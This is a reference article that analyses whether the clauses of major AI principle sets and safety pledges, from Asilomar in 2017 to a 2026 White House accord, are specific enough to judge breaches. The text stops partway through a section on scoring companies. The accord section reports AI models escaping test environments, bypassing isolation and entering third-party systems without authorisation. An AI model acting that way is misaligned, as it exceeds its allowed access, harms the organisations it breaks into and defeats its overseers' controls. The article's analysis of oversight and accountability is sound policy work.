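# Whether published AI principles are specific enough for violations to be judged

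## What are published AI principles, and what does it take to judge that one was broken?

Published AI principles are lists of statements about how people and organisations should develop or use artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers, companies and governments have issued many of them since about 2017. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, reported at least 84 initiatives that had produced one. Each list, or principle set, consists of clauses, which are separately stated promises, rules or aims. Some clauses express hopes that hardly anyone would oppose, such as that AI should be fair, while others contain numbers and dates. Critics regularly accuse signatories of breaking clauses, the signatories usually deny it, and many of these disputes are never resolved. A clause is checkable if one can say what evidence would show that somebody broke it.

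### The kinds of document

Some sets of AI principles have individual signatories. The best known of these is the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, a list of 23 short statements. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, coordinated the drafting around a conference in California and now counts 5,720 signatories. They signed for themselves, so researchers' signatures do not commit their employers.

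In a charter, a company states its own principles. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published its Charter in 2018. The Charter is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI "commits" to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, but makes only the weaker promise to "strive" to lead in certain areas.

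Companies also make pledges to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, led by the United Kingdom and South Korea, companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that 20 organisations joined, including Anthropic, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, and that each had to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

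A safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which capability levels in its models require which safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea in 2023 and that twelve developers have since published such a policy. The first was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which originally consisted of promises that if a model reached a given capability, Anthropic would put a given safeguard in place or pause.

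*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) compared 21 major guidelines, which ranged in length from 75 words (Microsoft's) to more than 108,000 (a volume from the engineers' association IEEE). The Asilomar principles had 646 words and OpenAI's Charter 441. But length is a poor guide to how much a text commits anyone to. One of the easiest promises in the field to check is a thirteen-word sentence that the AI company xAI published in February 2025.

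### Judging and punishing

Judging a violation means establishing that someone's conduct fell outside what a clause allowed. This is separate from punishing it, because a clear violation can still go unpunished. Hagendorff asked whether ethics guidelines change what AI developers decide and answered "No, most often not", but this is mainly a complaint about punishment, because it points to the weakness of the available penalties, such as damage to a reputation.

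Outsiders judge AI companies even without the power to punish them. The Future of Life Institute, for example, grades the companies in a regular AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute also concluded that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments.

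A company may also lose staff and goodwill over an accusation that nobody ever proves. Some laws now add formal penalties. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer can be fined only after someone has judged that a violation occurred.

### Five questions to ask of a clause

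1. **Whom does the clause bind?** Asilomar principle 22 states that AI systems designed to improve or copy themselves rapidly "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". It names nobody who must impose the measures. A signatory, an employer and a government could each take the duty to be someone else's.
2. **What act does it require or forbid?** A permission cannot be broken. In its draft safety framework of February 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that on learning of an imminent and significantly harmful event it "would take steps" to stop it. In the updated framework of that August, xAI (2025) wrote that it "may take steps". No inaction could breach the second wording.
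3. **What triggers the duty, and by when must the act happen?** A trigger is the condition that brings a duty into force, such as a capability level or a product release. The Seoul commitments had a date. OpenAI's Charter contains a promise to stop competing with another project and assist it, which takes effect once that project "comes close to building AGI", a condition on which observers can disagree for years.
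4. **What evidence would show a breach?** For some clauses a web page is enough. For others the evidence sits in a company's internal records.
5. **Who decides?** An adjudicator is a person or body with authority to rule on whether someone broke a clause. Mittelstadt observes that medicine has professional boards, licensing schemes and ethics committees, which assess hard cases and identify negligence. AI development has nothing comparable.

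The first three questions are about a clause's specificity, or how precisely its wording states who must do what, under which conditions and by when. The fourth is about observability, or whether outsiders can get the evidence they need to judge if the clause was broken, which they may lack even when the clause is specific.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and generality

People call a principle "vague" for several different reasons, and the remedies differ.

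In the strict sense, a term is vague when it has borderline cases that knowing all the facts would not resolve. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Doubling the model's score on a hard reasoning test is clearly a material increase, and a gain of a tenth of a point clearly is not. Two honest readers could disagree about some gains in between, and further testing of the model would not settle the disagreement. Settling it would require a threshold, and any threshold would be somewhat arbitrary.

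A clause is ambiguous when it can reasonably be read in two ways, and one more sentence could usually have made the meaning clear. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, a group that tracks corporate AI safety policies, argued that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also act on their own over long periods. OpenAI broke its framework only if Gallagher's reading is correct. Two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, concluded that the text had only one reasonable reading. So people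 can disagree even about whether a clause is ambiguous, and in this case no independent body could settle the question before the model was released.

Generality is the least harmful of these, because a very general clause can allow many ways to comply and still have clear violations. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. The twelve policies on METR's list meet that description in quite different ways, but a signatory that published nothing would plainly have broken the promise.

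According to Mittelstadt, words like "fairness" and "dignity" raise a further difficulty because they name essentially contested concepts. People sincerely hold conflicting, reasoned views of what these concepts require because their political and philosophical beliefs differ. A company can resolve an ambiguity by saying which meaning it intended. But if it defines "fair" this way, it takes a side, and critics on the other side will still think it breaks the principle. Mittelstadt concludes that agreement on such words hides the disagreement until somebody tries to build something.

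### Rules, standards and open texture

Legal theorists have long worked on a version of this problem. In a 1992 article, Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards by when their content is decided. "Do not drive faster than 55 miles per hour" is a rule, because the lawmaker has decided what counts as too fast before anyone drives. "Do not drive at an excessive speed" is a standard, because a court decides much of that afterwards, case by case. Rules take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply and to predict. Kaplow therefore expected rules to be the better choice where the same situation recurs often.

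A standard works in law because a court eventually decides what it requires. Voluntary AI principles are mostly standards, but most have no court to interpret them. When a company promises "appropriate" or "adequate" safeguards, usually only the company itself decides what those words require.

The xAI draft of February 2025 falls between a standard and a rule. In it, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models, wrote that it intended to build "adequate safeguards" into Grok before general release, which is a standard. The draft later came closer to a rule by saying that safeguards are adequate only if Grok's results on listed tests fall within stated thresholds. But most of the thresholds in its tables were still written as "X%", with suggestions such as "e.g. 15%" beside them. xAI also allowed that the expected benefits of a release might outweigh the risks on a particular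 test.

Filling in the numbers does not remove every doubt either. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An ordinary car is clearly a vehicle, but the word does not settle whether an electric toy car is one, and the rule's author probably never considered the question. Hart called this feature of language open texture. Unlike ordinary vagueness, which concerns borderline cases that people can already identify, open texture means that new doubtful cases can arise for almost any term, including one that looked precise when it was written.

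xAI's August 2025 framework soon produced a dispute of roughly this sort. It contains a numerical limit for deployment: a model must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, a week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that it had built the model for coding, so the threshold did not apply. One can read that as a toy car in the park. The trouble for xAI is that the framework describes the limit as its criterion for "system deployment" and mentions no exception for coding tools, so a critic can reasonably say that this was an ordinary car. Gallagher adds that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater where it acts as an agent.

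### OpenAI's 20% pledge: a number that outsiders could not measure

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, its name for the problem of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intent. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), promised computing power, or compute: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

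The pledged 20% applies to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so later growth does not increase the amount pledged. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the pledge would cover 20. If its capacity later rose to 1,000 units, OpenAI could keep the pledge while giving the problem only 2% of its compute. OpenAI did not state in the announcement how much compute it had secured.

The schedule was also unclear. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, Kahn (2024) reported for Fortune that, according to one source familiar with the team's work, nobody gave the team a clear way to calculate the amount. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth. The first reading requires four times as much compute as the second. Under the last reading, OpenAI could not be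 in breach before July 2027, seven months from now.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that its allocation never came close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. Kahn also reported that leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, including the spare capacity that teams could seek between quarterly budgets. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members. The company did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

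OpenAI gave its account some weeks later, after five members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, to ask whether the company planned to honour the commitment. OpenAI answered that it would, NDTV (2024) reported, and Altman wrote on 1 August that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

The original text partly supports this reply. OpenAI called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute, so a shortfall in one team's budget does not by itself prove a breach. But the pledge was for superintelligence alignment, and the same announcement described the team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. If all safety work counts towards the 20%, then OpenAI's existing work counts too, and the pledge required much less of OpenAI.

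Kahn's sources make a strong case that the team did not get what it had expected. Whether OpenAI broke the pledge as worded remains open. To settle it, an outsider would need the amount of compute secured by July 2023, a definition of qualifying work, and the use of compute by every team doing such work. All of that lies inside the company. What did come out came from people who would speak only anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs or their shares. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to cancel the vested equity of former staff who criticised it. (Altman said that he had not known of the provision, that OpenAI had never used it and that the company would change it.)

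### xAI's framework deadline: a date that anyone could check

On 10 February 2025, as the summit in France opened, xAI published a draft that said, "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months." That made the deadline 10 May. The starting point is slightly uncertain because xAI (2025) also released a copy of the draft dated 20 February with the same sentence, which would move the deadline to 20 May. The updated framework is dated 20 August 2025, so xAI was 102 days late by the first deadline and 92 days late by the second.

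Anyone could establish this without a leak, an audit or xAI's cooperation. The only defence in the wording is the verb "plans", which arguably promises less than "will". The delay happened either way, but the choice of verb affects how harshly to describe it.

Gallagher gives a different figure, six months, for a different promise. The Seoul commitments required a safety framework by February 2025. According to Gallagher, xAI's draft "largely consisted of placeholders", so xAI met the requirement only in August. This accusation is harder to judge than the other because, although the date is just as public, someone must first decide whether a draft full of unset thresholds, applying only to "future models not currently in development", counts as a safety framework. The Seoul wording that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes does not settle that.

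xAI's February 2025 promise set a deadline for an update but did not specify its contents, so a much weaker document than the one published in August would have kept the promise in full if delivered by 10 May. The February draft had listed six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill with thresholds to be filled in, including a virology test on which expert virologists average 22.1%. In August xAI kept most of the tests but set no thresholds for them. It instead required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions from an internal set on biology and chemistry, and to stay under the 50% limit on MASK. It planned to add more thresholds. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. xAI has since issued another framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026).

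## Which clauses in the major principle sets can be checked?

The main disputes about AI developers' promises concern eight principle sets, from the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The clauses in these sets fall into three groups. Some can be checked from public evidence, such as a web page or a court record. Some are worded clearly enough to check, but only with inside access, because the evidence is in budgets, logs or contracts. The rest can't be checked until somebody defines a term.

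This classification is original to this reference and is based on whether one can describe conduct that would clearly break a clause and, if so, where the evidence would be. A clause belongs in the third group when any realistic accusation of breaking it would depend on what one of its words means. Borderline cases alone do not put a clause there, since nearly every clause has some.

### The Asilomar AI Principles

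The organisers of the Asilomar conference collected proposals from existing reports on the benefits and risks of AI, and participants revised the drafts before and during the meeting. A principle made the final list only if at least 90% of the attendees supported it, a rule that favours wording almost everyone can accept.

Of the 23 clauses, 3 can be checked from public evidence (numbers 8, 12 and 19) and 3 only with inside access (2, 7 and 16). The other 17 cannot be checked until somebody defines a term.

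Principle 12 holds that people should have the right to access, manage and control the data they generate. It doesn't specify who must grant this right, so a critic has to choose a country or company to judge. Anyone can then read the country's privacy law, or open the company's chatbot settings and see whether users can download and delete their conversations.

Principle 19 binds the signatories most directly, because it is the only one of the 23 that contains the words "we should". It concerns their opinions: they should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. A signatory who declared in an interview that machines will never match human scientists would violate it, and the interview would prove the violation.

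Principle 8 is a weaker member of the first group. It requires an autonomous system involved in a judicial decision to provide a satisfactory explanation that a competent human can audit. Court records often show whether any explanation existed. In State v. Loomis (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a computed risk score even though the software's developer kept its method a trade secret. The developer could reply that software that only advises a judge isn't "autonomous". If that is correct, the clause belongs in the third group.

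The clauses that can be checked only with inside access are less obvious. Principle 2 calls for investments in AI to be accompanied by funding for research on beneficial use. It sets no amount, so a company violates it only by funding no such research, which its budget would show. Principle 21 looks similar but belongs in the third group. It requires planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact", which nobody can measure, so nobody can tell whether a developer that spends 2% of its budget on safety is spending enough.

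Principle 7 requires that when an AI system causes harm, it be possible to find out why. A developer that kept no logs would clearly violate this, but outsiders can't see what logs it keeps. Principle 16 requires that humans choose whether to delegate decisions to AI systems. An agent that made a decision nobody had delegated to it would violate this, but the evidence would usually be in the developer's records, which outsiders can't see either.

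Among the remaining 17, principle 5 asks teams to "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards" but names no standards against which to judge corner-cutting. Principle 23 reserves superintelligence for "widely shared ethical ideals" and the benefit of all humanity, which every developer says it is serving. Principle 9 describes designers and builders as stakeholders in the moral implications of their systems but requires no particular act from them, so defining its terms would not make it checkable.

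Another reader might move principles 8 and 16 down, or principle 3 (on exchange between researchers and policy-makers) up. This would change the count by two or three, but most of the principles would stay in the third group.

California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018 with Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 (ACR 215). ACR 96, from the 2023–24 session, recited them and presented them as guiding values for AI development and policy. Neither resolution created a duty for anyone, because a concurrent resolution only records what the two chambers think. Under California's constitution, the legislature can make law only by statute and can enact a statute only by passing a bill. ACR 96 also left the principles' wording unchanged, so it supplied none of the missing definitions.

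### Google's principles and OpenAI's Charter

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the company's AI Principles in June 2018, after employees had protested against its work on Project Maven, a US military programme for analysing drone footage. The first of the text's two parts listed seven objectives, beginning with "Be socially beneficial". Google promised to proceed where "we believe" that the likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks. The words "we believe" make a breach very hard to show, because Google could have honestly believed that a project would turn out well even if it turned out badly. A critic would need access to Google's internal discussions to show that it had not believed this.

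The second part, which was worded more firmly, listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. One was weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury ...". Missile guidance software would clearly violate this clause. But much military work is secret, and a cloud contract can serve many purposes, so judging a real case usually requires seeing the contract. Another exclusion covered surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google cited no treaty or list of norms, and states that practise mass surveillance dispute that any such norm forbids it. The weapons clause therefore goes in the second group and the surveillance clause in the third. Google dropped all four exclusions in February 2025.

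In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project is "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger, which narrows "close" considerably. But the chance of success has to be estimated, and OpenAI did not say whose estimate counts. It also left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". The clause therefore stays in the third group, though it is one of the few there whose drafters visibly tried to make it specific.

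OpenAI could have published almost nothing from 2019 on without contradicting the Charter's clause on publication. The clause commits OpenAI to providing public goods and adds, "Today this includes publishing most of our AI research", which describes OpenAI's practice in April 2018. The Charter then predicts that safety and security concerns will reduce publication.

### Four sets that governments sponsored

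The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019 and revised them in 2024. Initially, 42 countries endorsed them. They consist of five principles for "AI actors", roughly everyone who builds or runs an AI system, and five recommendations for governments. None are legally binding. Most of the principles name broad values such as fairness and accountability, but part of the transparency principle is fairly specific: AI actors should make people aware that they are interacting with an AI system. A customer can check this by using the service. The duty is limited to what is "appropriate to the context", so it is debatable whether it covers a spam filter, for example, but a chatbot that posed as a human employee would clearly violate it. The Recommendation that contains the principles also gave an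 OECD committee five years to report on how countries were implementing it, and the report appeared in 2024.

The White House voluntary commitments of July 2023 are much closer to a list of tasks. The Biden administration negotiated them with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and eight more companies joined that September. Of the eight commitments, four are checkable from public evidence:

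- joining or setting up a forum for sharing safety standards
- giving outsiders incentives to report flaws
- marking AI-generated audio and images
- publishing reports on new models

Two of the commitments can be checked only with inside access: testing models for dangerous abilities before release, and protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The last two, prioritising research on the risks to society and helping to address "society's greatest challenges", can't be checked until somebody specifies how much priority or help is enough. By this count, half the commitments are publicly checkable, compared with 3 of the 23 Asilomar principles.

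It is unclear which models the reporting clause covers. The companies promised reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope", and the scope was models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, nearly every leading model since then is in scope. If it means the day of the release, a company that always released models slightly weaker than a rival's best would never owe a report. The commitments also had no fixed end date. The companies intended them to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, and whether that has happened is debatable.

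In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued the Hiroshima code of conduct, which lists 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Governments wrote the code and developers did not sign it, so it is harder to answer the first of the five questions, whom a clause binds, than it is for the American commitments. One action repeats much of the American reporting clause and calls for transparency reports on all significant new releases. Others include "appropriate measures" without defining "appropriate". Since 2025 the OECD has collected reports in which participating organisations describe how they apply the code, so outsiders can at least see who takes part.

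The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 have eight numbered clauses. Unlike any of the older sets, they require each company to define a vague term, intolerable risk, for itself. A company must "set out thresholds" at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it reduced them, and explain what it will do if a model reaches one. It must publish all this in its safety framework. In the extreme case, a company commits not to develop or deploy a model at all if it can't keep the risks below its thresholds.

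Anyone can check the duty to publish thresholds by reading a company's framework. Most thresholds in xAI's draft of February 2025 read "X%", which counts against it. Checking the duty to hold back a dangerous model requires inside access, because the company runs most of the tests and decides whether its safeguards are adequate. If a company writes a vague threshold, its commitment falls back into the third group. The Seoul text also lets companies withhold details where publishing them would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and the company is the first to judge what is disproportionate.

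### The White House Accord of September 2026

The newest set is also one of the shortest. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, with one page for signatures. It is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", though most people call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Donald Trump signed it with Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chip maker Nvidia (Jensen Huang). On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

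The signing followed several incidents in which AI models got into other organisations' computers. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered third-party systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The best known was a breach of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Deutscher reported in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) that the model responsible had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

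The accord sets out four "layers of controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time:

1. "Robust internal controls" monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also serve to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", in the wording given by Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.
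2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work, receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

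#### "Should" and "committed"

The accord states that companies "should" implement these layers, and journalists interpreted that verb differently. Deutscher wrote that the accord "urges" developers to adopt best practices and called the layers recommendations. The news agency ANI's account, in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), uses the verb "mandate" and describes companies as "required" to implement the layers. If "should" were the only verb, Deutscher's reading would be better, and a company without an auditor would merely have ignored advice.

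But the accord's closing paragraph is stronger. The signatories call the controls and audits critical there and write that, whether or not the law requires them, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". "This" most naturally refers to the four layers, since the sentence is about implementing them. Zuckerberg also described the result on the day as "principles and commitments" that the companies had agreed on, according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). So a signatory that never appointed an auditor could not reasonably argue that the word "should" made the appointment optional. It could only say that it had not appointed one yet, which the text allowed because it set no deadlines.

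#### What each layer would take to check

The first layer can be read as a promise about results or as a promise to have controls with a certain purpose. On the first reading, one serious intrusion by a company's model would show that the company had broken its promise. On the second, the intrusion would prove only that the controls had failed, and the company could still say that they were robust. The second reading fits the grammar better, because the sentence begins with implementing controls and then states what they are for. A critic would then have to show that the controls were not "robust", a word the accord doesn't define. On either reading, the incidents before 29 September are not breaches of the accord, because nobody had signed it yet.

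The second layer can be checked only from inside the company. A company can announce that it has a safety team, but only its internal decisions show whether that team can hold up a release or is overruled. Basu noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that, on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leadership had dismissed safety concerns from its own staff months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

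The external auditor is the most important addition, because an auditor gets the inside access that outsiders lack. A good audit could provide an independent check of a clause from the second group. But the accord doesn't set a standard for the audit, specify how often it must happen, or define "independent", and the audit's value depends on these details. An auditor whom the company picks and pays is independent in the sense used for financial accounts, but financial auditors also work under professional rules and a regulator. Standards for AI audits exist, but the accord doesn't require anyone to use one. Deutscher mentions a standard that the startup AIUC released in 2025 with input from AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms.

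The auditor's findings go to the board committee. The accord's stated purpose is to give the company, its customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", yet none of the four layers requires a company to publish anything. The public would learn that an auditor had found a serious problem only if the company disclosed it or somebody leaked it. It is reasonable to keep some details secret, since a detailed report on weak controls could help an attacker, but that doesn't justify withholding the auditor's name, the scope of the work or the overall verdict.

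The fourth layer can be partly checked from public evidence. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia are listed companies that disclose their board committees and which directors count as independent under stock-exchange rules. Anyone could look up whether one of those committees has this job. Again, only insiders can see whether it "ensures" that problems get fixed.

#### Who would decide

The accord gives nobody the authority to rule on breaches. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that it had no enforcement mechanisms. Trump listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by companies. IANS quotes Trump as saying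 that the companies would "be policing each other". In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report that he also suggested that about 10 people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. Overseeing the agreement would not in itself include the authority to rule on breaches.

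Some signatories presented the accord as unfinished. Amodei, who had been calling for slower development, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree to. Basu reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Duball quotes a harsher view from Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who holds that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. The accord leaves room for legislation, stating that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time.

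#### The dates added in December

Signatories can now be judged late because they have deadlines, which they lacked until recently. The White House announced that officials from its AI task force had met the six companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, 93 days after the signing, and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

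This repairs one of the accord's main gaps. The promise to work with an auditor was open-ended and now has a deadline, much like xAI's promise to update its framework within three months. From 1 January, a company with no auditor will have missed that deadline. Outsiders can easily check this if the companies name their auditors. Otherwise, they will have to rely on the companies or the White House. The January standards could also help define "robust" if they contain requirements that a company could fail.

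The accord's effect on conduct so far is harder to judge. Deutscher reports that the six companies already had several of its practices in place, including controls on dangerous abilities. A clause that describes what a company already does doesn't require anything new of it, but does make it harder for the company to stop quietly.

### The eight sets side by side

The table gives one or two telling clauses from each document.

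| Principle set | Clause | Group | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar (2017) | 12: people can access, manage and control their data | Public evidence | Laws and product settings are open to view |
| Asilomar (2017) | 21: mitigation "commensurate" with a risk's expected impact | Undefined term | Nobody can measure the amount required |
| Google (2018) | No weapons or similar technology whose main purpose is injury | Inside access | Clear cases exist, but contracts are often secret |
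| Google (2018) | No surveillance that violates accepted norms | Undefined term | Google did not identify the norms |
| OpenAI Charter (2018) | Stop competing with a project that is close to AGI | Undefined term | "Close" and "value-aligned" depend on someone's judgement |
| OECD (2019) | Tell people when they are dealing with AI | Public evidence | A user can test the service |
| White House (2023) | Publish a report for each significant new model in scope | Public evidence | The report is online or it isn't, though the scope is ambiguous |
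| White House (2023) | Protect unreleased model weights | Inside access | Security arrangements are confidential |
| Hiroshima code (2023) | Publish transparency reports on significant releases | Public evidence | As for the White House clause |
| Hiroshima code (2023) | Take "appropriate measures" against risks | Undefined term | No test of what is appropriate |
| Seoul (2024) | Publish a safety framework by the summit in France | Public evidence | A document and a date |
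| Seoul (2024) | Hold back a model whose risks exceed the thresholds | Inside access | The company runs most of the tests |
| Accord (2026) | Appoint an independent external auditor | Inside access | Public only if the company names the auditor |
| Accord (2026) | Run "robust" internal controls | Undefined term | No standard yet for "robust" |

### Are procedures checkable and outcomes not?

Clauses about procedure (publish a report, test a model, appoint an auditor) tend to be easier to check than clauses about outcomes (benefit humanity, be safe, avoid a race), with some exceptions. In the table, every clause about publishing a document is in the first group, and every clause about benefiting humanity, in all eight sets, is in the third. The 2023 commitments are much easier to check than the Asilomar principles partly because the companies promised to carry out tasks, whereas the Asilomar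 attendees mostly described a good future.

Some clauses about procedure are still hard to check. Asilomar's principle 5, which asks teams to cooperate, is among the least checkable, and so is a promise to "prioritise" research. Testing and appointments are also harder for outsiders to see than publication. A company can test a model thoroughly, or not at all, without outsiders noticing, unless it has also promised to report the results.

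Some outcome clauses, however, are quite easy to check. The OECD's clause on AI interactions calls for people to know what they are dealing with, which any user can check. Google's weapons clause ruled out a kind of product instead of prescribing a review process, and it was still the firmest clause in the 2018 text. The accord's clause on hacking could also be checked if read as a promise about results, because the victim of an intrusion is outside the company and has its own records.

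A better predictor of checkability is whether breaking the clause would involve a definite event or omission that leaves a trace outside the company. Publishing always leaves a trace, as does missing a publication deadline. Hiring an auditor leaves one if somebody announces it. A slow loss of caution under competitive pressure and a gradual failure to share prosperity leave hardly any trace, even when they do much more harm than a late report.

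The clauses that outsiders can check most easily often don't capture what the drafters cared about. A company can keep its promise to publish a model report even if the report is thin, or to hire an auditor by 31 December even if the auditor is inexperienced or later finds that the controls don't work. Drafters can partly fix this by specifying what the report or audit must contain, as the Seoul commitments do by requiring a framework to include thresholds.

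## What happens when researchers score companies against their pledges?

To score companies against a pledge, researchers have to decide what each vague promise requires and how to treat a company that has published nothing. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in detail for the eight commitments of 2023 in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. Of the 16 companies, OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was just over half. A company can lose a point because it broke its promise, because it published no evidence of keeping it, or because the scorers asked for more than it had promised.

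### From 8 commitments to 480 scores

The 16 companies are the 15 that joined in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to an excerpt from the text. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

The researchers counted only material that companies had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, model reports and product policies. They ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis so that each company controlled its score through what it chose to publish. They collected the main documents by hand, then used the AI search service Perplexity to look for more. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI and Nova for Amazon.

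Two members of the research team independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people who each awarded points at random about half the time would agree on about half the pairs, so the scorers got roughly halfway from chance to full agreement. The team names ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements.

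The average score was 52% in the full version of the paper and 53% in the shortened version in the conference proceedings. Some other figures also differ, and the table gives both versions.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 50% or 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
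| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Publishing reports on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Every indicator counts equally, so the seven on reporting make up almost a quarter of a company's total. Weighting the eight commitments equally instead would lower the overall average to 48% or 49% and put Microsoft ahead of Google.

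The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership itself earned a company two points for sharing information, but two points add only about 7 percentage points to a score, so most of the gap has other causes.

### How a promise about bug bounties became two indicators

In the fourth commitment, companies promised to set up "bounty systems, contests, or prizes to incent the responsible disclosure of weaknesses" or "to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". The scorers had to make several choices to turn this into points:

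1. They split the sentence into two indicators, one for a new bounty, contest or prize and one for adding AI systems to an existing programme.
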